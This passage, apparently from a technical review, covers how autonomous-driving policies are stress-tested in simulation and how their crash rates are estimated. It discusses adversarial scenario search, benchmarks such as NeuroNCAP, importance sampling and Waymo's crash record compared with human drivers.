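1. Run a few scattered cases.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts f at untested settings and estimates its own uncertainty.
3. Choose a setting where the predicted danger or the uncertainty is high.
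4. Run it, update the model and repeat.

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) compared this method with a full grid, using a rule-based planner that approached a slower vehicle on a two-lane road. The grid varied both vehicles' speeds and the starting gap, and took 1,331 runs. In some runs the car left the road, and in others the planner found no solution. The Bayesian search typically found an example of each failure in fewer than 100 runs. Greedy versions, which stayed close to the worst case found so far, missed one kind of failure in up to half of the searches.

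The comparison with a grid overstates the method's advantage. Failures made up about 8% of the grid, so random sampling would find both kinds after about 37 runs on average. The searches also stopped once they had found both known kinds, but a tester with a new policy doesn't know how many kinds exist. Bayesian search should be more useful when failures are much rarer, but this experiment doesn't show that.

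Evolutionary search also maximises a danger score, but it does not use a statistical model. The software runs a set of cases, keeps the most dangerous, combines their parameter values, changes some at random, and runs the resulting cases. The method suits scenarios that mix continuous values, such as speed, with discrete ones, such as the lane.

### Adaptive stress testing

The methods so far choose a scenario's settings before it starts. In adaptive stress testing, the software also chooses what happens at every moment, for instance how a pedestrian accelerates or how much noise a sensor adds. Engineers first used the method on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) states its objective as finding the most likely path to a failure:

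maximise p(x₁|s₁) × p(x₂|s₂) × …, provided that the run ends in a failure,

where xₜ is the disturbance at time t and p(xₜ|sₜ) is its probability density in the current situation sₜ. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and receives this reward:

- R, a constant bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- −m if the run ends without one, where m is the miss distance, such as the gap between car and pedestrian;
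- log p(x|s) at every earlier step.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the gap between R and −m is large enough, the program learns to cause a failure first and then to make it as likely as possible.

Koren and colleagues applied the method to a car at a pedestrian crossing. Their program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor noise. The car ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the search exploited this.

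Their reward replaced log p with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far a disturbance is from the average one, in standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, one disturbance of three standard deviations is exactly as likely as nine disturbances of one standard deviation each. The new reward is −1.4 for the single disturbance and −6.2 for the nine together. A search with this reward is therefore biased toward sudden events, and the path it returns may not be the most likely one.

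Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, also found that the search often returned collisions the car could not avoid, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and that it kept returning similar ones. They changed the reward to count only collisions in which the car had broken a set of formal rules on safe distance and braking. The car was blameless in most collisions found with the original reward, but in most of those found with the new one it had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. To address the repetition, they added a separate bonus for paths unlike earlier ones.

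Rewarding likely events can also steer the search away from failures, since the most likely behaviour is usually safe. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) addresses this with Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems in which rewards give little guidance. It found failures without using the distance between car and pedestrian.

Newer work combines several searches. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) first trained a hostile car by reinforcement learning, then used evolutionary search to vary the starting positions, lanes and speeds while replaying that car's actions. The combination found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained car alone. The tested policies were learned, but they received exact positions in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

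*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) divides the search for failures among software agents that share their findings. On a simulated highway, the agents found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, compared with 12 for a single agent. Their advantage was less clear at a roundabout.

### Gradients, generators and language models

A search needs fewer attempts if the software can calculate how a small change in another car's steering would affect the danger. In a gradient-based attack, the software represents the other car's motion as acceleration and steering at each time step, calculates the resulting path, and predicts how the policy will respond. It then adjusts the controls to minimise a collision objective, such as the distance between the two cars. Every stage must be differentiable, meaning that the effect of a small change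 can be calculated through it.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks. KING (2022) calculated gradients through a simplified model of vehicle motion in CARLA. STRIVE (2022) adjusted the internal variables of a learned traffic model, which helps keep the attack close to recorded driving.

Diffusion models generate traffic paths by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. SAFE-SIM (2024) guided those steps with a collision cost to favor paths that were both realistic and dangerous. CTG++ (2023) used a language model to turn a written request into the cost function. These methods generate traffic movements, but a camera-based policy also needs images.

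*Challenger* (2025) used a video generator to produce driving scenes. In open-loop tests, these scenes raised some models' collision rates to as much as 26 times their level on nuScenes. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) instead edited three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded drives. Its software picked a point on the recorded path and planned a route for another car that would reach it at the same moment. It found a feasible route in 979 of 1,060 attempts. The researchers selected 259 of these for rendering, and 188 passed checks on the road layout, the images and the visibility of the other car.

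A language model can turn a tester's description of an event into a scenario, with positions and movements for the simulator. Language models are good at proposing new kinds of scenario, but they are optimized to match the description rather than to make the policy fail, so the tester still needs to search within each kind of scenario for the dangerous settings.

### NeuroNCAP and Gen-NCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-loop benchmark that rebuilds recorded nuScenes drives and puts another vehicle on a collision course with the policy's car. Its three types of scenario are modelled on Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme. The other vehicle stands in the lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. If the policy's car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. The benchmark bases its scenarios on 14 drives and runs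 each scenario 100 times with small random changes.

A run scores 5 if the car avoids the collision, and otherwise

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ),

where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore scores 2. The table shows collision rates in per cent for two end-to-end models, with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from detected objects. It also includes a simple rule that uses the same models' detections and brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead.

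| Driver | Standing | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, uncorrected | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 | 88.6 |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 | 68.7 |
| VAD, uncorrected | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| Braking rule with VAD's detections | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.7 |

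With the braking rule, the car avoided more than 90% of the stationary vehicles, so both models had detected them well enough, and the uncorrected plans were at fault. Braking can't prevent the head-on collisions because the other vehicle keeps coming, so the car has to steer. The benchmark has no pedestrians or rain, and the other vehicle never reacts.

*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues) extended the idea to 300 scenarios of eight types, built from 47 nuScenes clips. One model creates a three-dimensional object from a text prompt. The language model GPT-4o chooses the object's size and uses an image and a map of the surrounding objects to write its path. A video diffusion model repairs blurred or badly fitted parts of the images as the simulation runs.

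All four tested policies crashed in most scenarios: DiffusionDrive in 85.0%, VAD in 85.3%, UniAD in 86.3% and SparseDrive in 87.6%. With 300 scenarios, differences of two or three percentage points could be chance. With rates this high, even a good driver may have been unable to avoid some of the collisions, but the scores don't measure how many.

Gen-NCAP also scores the severity of a collision as 100/(1 + k·s·v), where k depends on the type of object, s is its size and v is the car's speed. Higher scores mean less severe collisions. VAD had the highest score, 39.4, while DiffusionDrive scored only 27.5 despite having the fewest collisions. Gen-NCAP's "responsiveness" score rises with acceleration and with distance from the recorded path. Testers should treat it cautiously, because a swerve into another vehicle can raise it as much as a swerve to safety.

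### Searching with a distilled copy of the planner

Seyam and colleagues wanted attacks tailored to one camera-based policy. A direct search would have required rendering new video for every attempt, and one 5.4-second clip from six cameras took 1.4 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). They estimated that 50 attacks would need about 4,300 GPU-hours even without gradients, so they searched in four stages, using a copy of the policy that needed less compute.

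1. They copied the part of the policy that plans and left its weights unchanged. In place of the part that processes images, they trained a small network that takes the true positions of vehicles, the lanes and the car's own state. They trained it to reproduce both the original's internal signals and its planned paths, a technique called distillation.
2. They used gradients through this copy to steer one hostile car towards the policy's planned path, with penalties for leaving the road, hitting other traffic or moving unrealistically. To avoid repeating one kind of attack, the search filled a grid of 25 cells that differed in timing and angle of approach. It kept the closest attack from each original scene.
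3. With the hostile car's path fixed, a separate search looked for an escape. They rejected an attack if no path could clear the other car by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. This removed 15% of the attacks.
4. They rendered 50 surviving scenes per policy and trained the policy's planning part on the escapes, mixed with ordinary driving. The part that processes images did not change.

The search took about 30 GPU-hours per policy and the rendering another 70. The table compares collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs, after training on different sets of 50 scenes.

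| Training scenes | SparseDrive (%) | DiffusionDrive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recovery from displaced positions | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted standing and oncoming cars | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Near misses aimed at no particular policy | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Attacks on the other policy | 15.7 | 30.8 |
| Attacks on the same policy | 12.2 | 19.2 |

Normal driving hardly changed. Collision rates on ordinary nuScenes scenes fell slightly, and the average path error rose by at most 0.06 m.

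The researchers attribute the gains to targeting the specific policy. This explanation fits DiffusionDrive better, which kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points of improvement when it trained on attacks against SparseDrive. SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points when it trained on attacks against DiffusionDrive, so most of its gain did not require tailored attacks. The scripted scenes also used different escape paths as training labels. Training on the scripted scenes with the new escape paths lowered DiffusionDrive's rate to 30.8%, so the labels explain 3.5 points of the 15.1-point difference between the scripted and tailored scenes.

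A tester who wants to find failures rather than retrain the policy has to confirm each attack on the real policy. In the rendered scenes, the original SparseDrive hit the hostile car in 32 of 50 and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, the copies predicted only 57% and 54% of the collisions in the real policies' plans, so searching with the copies probably misses many weaknesses. Each scene also has only one hostile vehicle, and no pedestrian or cyclist attacks.

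Baselines differ between studies, so results are comparable only within each study. Theocharous and colleagues measured a collision rate of 52.7% for the original SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP, while Seyam and colleagues started from 28.0%. Theocharous and colleagues reached about the same level, 28.2%, only after additional training.

### From crashes to causes

A successful search can leave an engineer with hundreds of crashes. Humeniuk and colleagues described each crash as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collision", and grouped sequences that could be made identical with a few changes. This reduced about 200 failures per policy to about 12 groups, which leaves much less to read. However, two crashes with the same events can have different causes. Rerunning the crashes with one thing changed, such as the approach speed, can distinguish those causes.

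Seyam and colleagues instead divided DiffusionDrive's NeuroNCAP collisions by whether the policy had detected the other vehicle. They counted a vehicle as detected if the policy's own detections included it at least half the time while it was between 5 and 35 m away. The policy had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of collision episodes, and they concluded that the bottleneck was planning.

This definition can attribute a crash to planning even when detection came very late. Suppose two cars approach each other at a combined 20 m/s, so the gap shrinks from 35 to 5 m in 1.5 seconds. If the policy first detects the other car at 20 m, it detects it for half of that time but has only one second before impact. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% lowers the share of collisions counted as detected to 89.3%, so late or patchy detection probably explains only some of them.

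The 95.9% should also be compared with episodes that ended safely. The table below, calculated from the published breakdown, shows how often DiffusionDrive crashed with and without detection.

| Scenario | Episodes with detection (%) | Crashed when detected (%) | Crashed when missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 89.7 | 8 | 0 |
| Head-on | 94.2 | 56 | 79 |
| Side | 100.0 | 50 | – |
| All | 93.1 | 30 | 17 |

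DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 93.1% of all episodes, so most collisions would involve a detected vehicle even if detection had no effect on crashing. In the head-on scenarios, it crashed more often when it failed to detect the vehicle. This does not show in the overall figures because most of the vehicles it failed to detect were stationary, and it avoided those anyway.

A policy can also detect a vehicle correctly but mispredict where it will go. Ljungbergh and colleagues counted a position given by UniAD or VAD as correct if it overlapped the other vehicle or was within 2 m of its centre. For head-on vehicles 5 to 15 m away, VAD's success rate fell from 96% for the present position to 65% for the position three seconds later. If DiffusionDrive makes similar errors, some of the failures attributed to its planning are prediction failures.

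The training results are better evidence that the planner was at fault than the 95.9% figure is. Collisions roughly halved although the image-processing part stayed fixed, so the policy already had the information it needed to prevent many of them. Theocharous and colleagues also froze SparseDrive's perception during training. Its collision rate fell by a relative 46%, while the share of target vehicles it detected rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%. But the same approach barely helped UniAD, whose collision rate went from 66.7% to 65.2%. A planner can also learn to compensate for late detections, for example by keeping a larger margin, so an improvement from training does not prove that perception was adequate.

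The evidence shows that complete failure to detect a vehicle explains few of these collisions, and that better planning can prevent many of them. It does not show that planning alone caused 95.9% of them. A more direct test would replay the same episodes with true positions and forecasts and count the remaining collisions. The finding applies only to vehicles in well-rendered scenes, and perception may matter far more for a pedestrian in the rain.

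### Are the failures plausible?

One objection to adversarial testing is that a sufficiently hostile driver can hit any car, so a search that is free to create such drivers will produce crashes that don't reveal a flaw in the policy. Early results from adaptive stress testing show that this happens.

Checks can remove many of these cases, but each check depends on a judgement. Humeniuk and colleagues rejected collisions in which the hostile car had cut in or braked too close, assuming a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If both cars travel at 90 km/h, their formula accepts a gap of 10 m. A human driver who needs one second to react would travel 25 m in that time, so a human could not avoid some of the failures they count as valid. The shorter reaction time may be a fair standard for a computer, provided the tester states it.

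An escape path is a stronger check than a distance rule because it shows that a solution exists. Fail2Drive used a rule-based expert for the same purpose. Neither check shows that another driver would behave as the scenario requires. Seyam and colleagues' hostile car and AlpaSim's recorded traffic both follow fixed paths, even when a real driver would brake.

Engineers can learn about a policy from a failure even if the exact situation may never occur on the road, such as when the policy ignores a car that crosses its path at an unusual angle. But a count of such failures, like Fail2Drive's percentages, is not a failure rate on the road. Estimating that rate, with importance sampling for example, requires a model of how often each case occurs.

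### What the scenario language leaves out

The other objection is harder to answer. A search can vary only the parameters it is given, and no setting of the van scenario's two parameters will produce a steel beam hanging from a crane. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that tree-like lists of attributes are too limited for a complex ODD and points to ontologies, which also record how things relate to each other. A beam attached to a crane beside a lane is easier to describe in an ontology, but someone still has to include cranes in it.

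More varied searches are also limited to what they can control. Seyam and colleagues' search found six types of attack that no one had specified, including cut-ins, head-on approaches and sudden braking. All six involved only one vehicle's movement on the road, because that was all the search could control.

Language models and image generators greatly widen the range of test scenarios, because a tester can ask for almost any object in words. That range is still limited by the prompts and by what the models learned. Road incidents, near misses and supervised drives supply events that nobody thought to describe. Engineers can turn each event into a new logical scenario and search variations of it. For example, one real encounter with a hanging beam can become a family of tests with different beam heights, positions and lighting.

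A search that finds no failures therefore shows only that this method, with this number of runs, found none within these parameters. The tester should publish the parameters and their ranges with the result, so that readers can see what the search left out, such as cranes.

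## From failures found to failure rates

The share of a search's runs that end in a crash is not the failure rate on the road, because engineers do not choose situations in proportion to how often they occur. In the van scenario, for example, the grid gave every pedestrian speed the same weight, although far more pedestrians walk than run. Repeats can also inflate the number of failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 reported failures, only four of them distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that had no bearing on how the policy should drive.

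### Rare conditions inside a good average

A fleet's overall crash rate R is a weighted sum over driving conditions:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ,

where w is the share of miles driven in a condition and r is the crash rate in that condition. The table applies this to the imaginary robotaxi. The rates are invented and count crashes per million miles.

| Condition | Share of miles (%) | Robotaxi's rate | Contribution to R | Human drivers' rate |
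|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Dry night | 25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Rainy day | 4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Rainy night | 1 | 20.0 | 0.20 | 8 |
| All | 100 | – | 0.79 | 3.63 |

The robotaxi crashes 78% less often than human drivers overall, but on rainy nights it crashes two and a half times as often as they do. Rainy nights account for 1% of its miles and a quarter of its crashes. A company could publish only the overall figure without misreporting anything.

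The average also depends on where the fleet drives. If the company moves the same software to a city where rainy nights make up 5% of the miles and dry nights 21%, R rises from 0.79 to 1.56.

Early road data would probably not reveal the problem. In its first million miles, the fleet drives 10,000 miles on rainy nights. The expected number of crashes in those miles is 0.2, so the chance of seeing none is 82%.

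### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure probability is still about 1%.

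The same rule works for miles. If the robotaxi has no crashes in 10,000 rainy-night miles, its crash rate on rainy nights could still be as high as 300 per million miles. To show that the rate is below the human rate of 8 per million, the fleet needs 375,000 rainy-night miles without a crash, or 37.5 million miles in total. The rule also assumes that the trials represent the conditions being assessed, so crash-free miles on dry nights do not count.

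Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to deaths. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.1, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, it would need about 430 million. If the fleet's true rate is 20% below the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly 13 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 22 million miles a year, so these tests would take them from 12 to about 600 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

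Their calculation assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that developers take many precautions and so have some justified confidence before the first mile. It is more useful to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence. But the contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on how confident people are at the start.

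### Making dangerous events more frequent

Simulation can reduce the number of miles needed. In importance sampling, a tester makes dangerous events much more common than they are in traffic, then corrects the results for the difference.

Let P(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and c(x) the chance that the policy crashes in it. The crash probability is the sum of P(x)·c(x) over all situations. Now let q(x) be the probability of x in the test. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

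p = Σ P(x)·c(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · c(x).

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from the test. To estimate it, the tester weights each crash by the likelihood ratio W = P(x)/q(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of tests. The estimate is correct on average if q is above zero for every situation in which a crash can happen on the road.

Suppose the robotaxi passes a parked van. Usually nobody steps out, sometimes a pedestrian walks out, and very rarely one runs out. The tester simulates 10,000 such passes. The table shows the average result, using invented probabilities.

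| Situation | Probability on the road | Chance of a crash | Share of tests | Weight | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 0.9979 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian walks out | 0.0020 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian runs out | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.00025 | 400 | 0.10 |

The policy crashes in 4.8% of the 10,000 tests, but dividing the weighted crash total of 0.50 by the number of tests gives an estimated rate of 5 crashes per 100,000 passes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1 to 5.9. Without importance sampling, the tester would need 2.5 million passes for the same precision.

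### How one bad weight ruins the estimate

The tester chooses q by guessing what is dangerous. Suppose the tester thinks only running pedestrians matter, and gives them 80% of the tests and walkers a share of 0.0001. A crash with a walker then has a weight of 0.002/0.0001 = 20.

In 10,000 tests, there will be about one walker, and the policy will probably not hit that one. In 98% of such studies, the tester sees no crash with a walker and estimates 1 crash per 100,000 passes, which is five times too low. The confidence interval, about 0.93 to 1.07, is narrower than in the good test because the observed crashes all have nearly the same small weight. In the other 2% of studies, a single crash with a walker adds 20 to the weighted total, and the estimate jumps to about 200 per 100,000, forty times too high. The method is still correct on average over many studies, but the estimate from any single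 study is far off.

One remedy is defensive sampling, in which the software draws a fixed share of tests from the natural distribution. With a share of one half, no weight in this example can exceed 2. This reduces the worst overestimates, but 81% of studies would still contain no crash with a walker and give the same low estimate. A tester should therefore look at the largest weights, repeat the study with a different q and, where feasible, check the result against a long run of natural driving.

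Automated methods also make this mistake. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated crashes with those found by the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts q towards the failures already found. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method missed two groups of crashes that were prominent in the true distribution, and in another it found no crashes at all. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes more generally that it is hard to quantify confidence in such estimates from a limited number of simulations, and proposes an estimator with guaranteed error limits.

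### Accelerated testing in Michigan

A real drive involves many vehicles making many decisions, and the weight of a test is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If the software alters 100 decisions and each ratio is either ½ or 2, the weights can range from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, which makes the estimate useless.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. Their simulated motorway traffic followed behaviour recorded from human drivers in Michigan. At each moment, the software scored every possible manoeuvre by multiplying how often drivers make it by how likely it was to cause a crash. If any nearby vehicle had a high enough score, the software sometimes drew that vehicle's next manoeuvre from the dangerous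 ones.

One of the two tested policies, trained by reinforcement learning, crashed in 4.6% of the 400-metre tests. After reweighting, its estimated crash rate was one per 1.54 million miles, to within about 30% at 90% confidence. The estimate required 23,200 tests, compared with 141 million in natural traffic. The error range covers only chance variation within the simulator, not any difference between simulated and real drivers. The policy also received positions and speeds directly, so the estimate leaves out perception errors.

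In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability of a dangerous move at each moment. A danger score still determined which vehicle would make the move and what the move would be. By the same score, more than 99% of moments in traffic were not critical, and they removed those moments from the training data. In the basic motorway test, the method cut the number of tests needed by a factor of about 2,100. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other.

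One of their training variants shows the danger of a bad q. It caused more and more crashes as training went on, but its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. A tester who judged variants by the number of crashes they found would have preferred this one.

Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into steps, such as a gap below 2 m, then a gap below 1 m given the first, then contact given the second, and multiplying their probabilities. Five steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in 100,000, and each step is common enough to measure. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but said that these are limited in scenarios with many parameters.

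### Recent estimates

The Michigan group has since estimated crash rates for Autoware.Universe, a modular, open-source driverless system. *TeraSim* (2025) gave the planner the true positions of other road users and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the human rate used for comparison, which rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles between the two papers.

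Liu and colleagues first checked their simulated traffic against the real crash rate. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. The test covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather on roads with a 30 mph limit.

They also ran fixed scenarios. Autoware hit the pedestrian in none of 50 cases at a marked crossing, but in 79% of 33 cases where someone crossed elsewhere. By the rule of three, the first result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 6% in that mix of cases. The only end-to-end model they tested was version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. A Tesla running it passed both of its scenarios on the track, but two scenarios are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

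Error bars on a camera-based learned policy's test results may not apply to its crash rate on the road. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the share of test scenes in which each of three models avoided a collision. For AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, the intervals after further training lie entirely above the original model's, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck in the choice of scenes. The intervals don't measure crashes per mile, because the paper doesn't weight the scenes by how often they occur. The third model, LAW, scored well before the extra training mainly because it often stalled.

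### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo's own crash record is the largest body of evidence on commercial driverless cars. It covers the whole service, including sensors, remote assistance and several generations of software, so it does not give a failure rate for a learned policy.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, according to a late September 2026 update reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that US regulators require and compares their rate per million miles with the rate of police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same counties. The comparison leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

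| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

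Two design choices could have distorted the result. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

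The reduction varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96% and those with pedestrians by 93%, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) suggests why front-to-rear crashes fell less. In its data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

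The most useful outside check is a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the reports of every company's crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower for Waymo. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than for human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

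The results by city are less uniform. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and periods, but a gap this wide is a reason to be careful with any single city's figure.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for all human drivers and 86% lower than for drivers of recent cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

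### What the critics dispute

Critics accept more of this record than the headlines suggest. Philip Koopman, who has long studied the safety of automated vehicles, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet". Waymo agrees that its mileage is too low to judge fatalities and does not report them separately. Its total mileage is close to the 273 million miles calculated earlier, but that calculation was based on no deaths occurring and on a national fatality rate that includes motorways.

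A second dispute is over which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, whom a robotaxi passenger would not otherwise have hired. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the claim wrong, and City Journal argues that Waymo does better once the statistics are comparable. For the claim to be true on Waymo's figures, with the same definition of a serious crash, New York's for-hire drivers would need a crash rate below about a twentieth of the human average in Waymo's cities. That is hard to believe, although professional drivers may well be somewhat safer than average.

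Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answers "We don't know". Some sceptics also say that the raw data are missing. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download the crash reports, and that outside reviewers who did so found only occasional errors. This is a fair answer for Waymo but not for the whole industry. IIHS points out that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies, but this method cannot show whether crashes are rare.

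On current evidence, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. The evidence does not cover deaths, snow or other companies.

### A low crash rate with a recurring failure

The same cars can still repeat one particular error. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that they kept passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Such an error barely changes the average injury rate. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus 50 times per million miles and passes one in 50 of them illegally, which comes to 271 illegal passes over 271 million miles. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child, the error adds 0.0001 to an injury rate of 0.67 per million miles. All these numbers except the mileage and the 0.67 are invented, but no plausible values would make the error visible in the total.

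Crash statistics are also too sparse to show that a system drives safely in a rare condition. A condition that makes up 1% of Waymo's driving accounts for 2.7 million miles. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 10 injury crashes and 0.6 serious ones, so they could easily have no serious crashes either.

### What the estimates leave out

Every estimate of a failure rate depends on a list of conditions and how often each occurs. In Michigan's motorway simulations, a steel beam hanging across the lane has zero probability, however many tests are run. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they varied traffic and road layout but not weather. The human data in Waymo's comparison include no appreciable driving in snow, and because the mileage figures are annual averages, the company cannot adjust for the time of day.

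Road records avoid some of these omissions because they include whatever the fleet encounters on the street. But the mix of scenarios changes as a company expands, and two versions of the software rarely face the same conditions. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) proposes to find where the mix has shifted between two road tests and adjust the scores, although this can only reweight situations the cars have encountered.

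The software also changes between estimates. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan group, describes a "seesaw problem" in which engineers retrain a model to fix one failure, and later another side of the same problem or a new problem appears. The old version's crash rate is then only indirect evidence about the new version.

Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because each release has too few on its own, and it relies on separate checks before each release. If the newest release had driven 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, its rate could still be as high as 0.15 per million miles by the rule of three, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Those miles would establish a reduction of only 29%, while the pooled record shows a reduction of 95%.

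## What failures on public roads show

A system with a low crash rate can still make the same error repeatedly, so testers also study single incidents. In the United States, the main public sources are the recall reports and investigation files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. These filings show how deployed systems behave near their limits, but they do not prove a fault in a learned policy, because companies seldom name the failed component.

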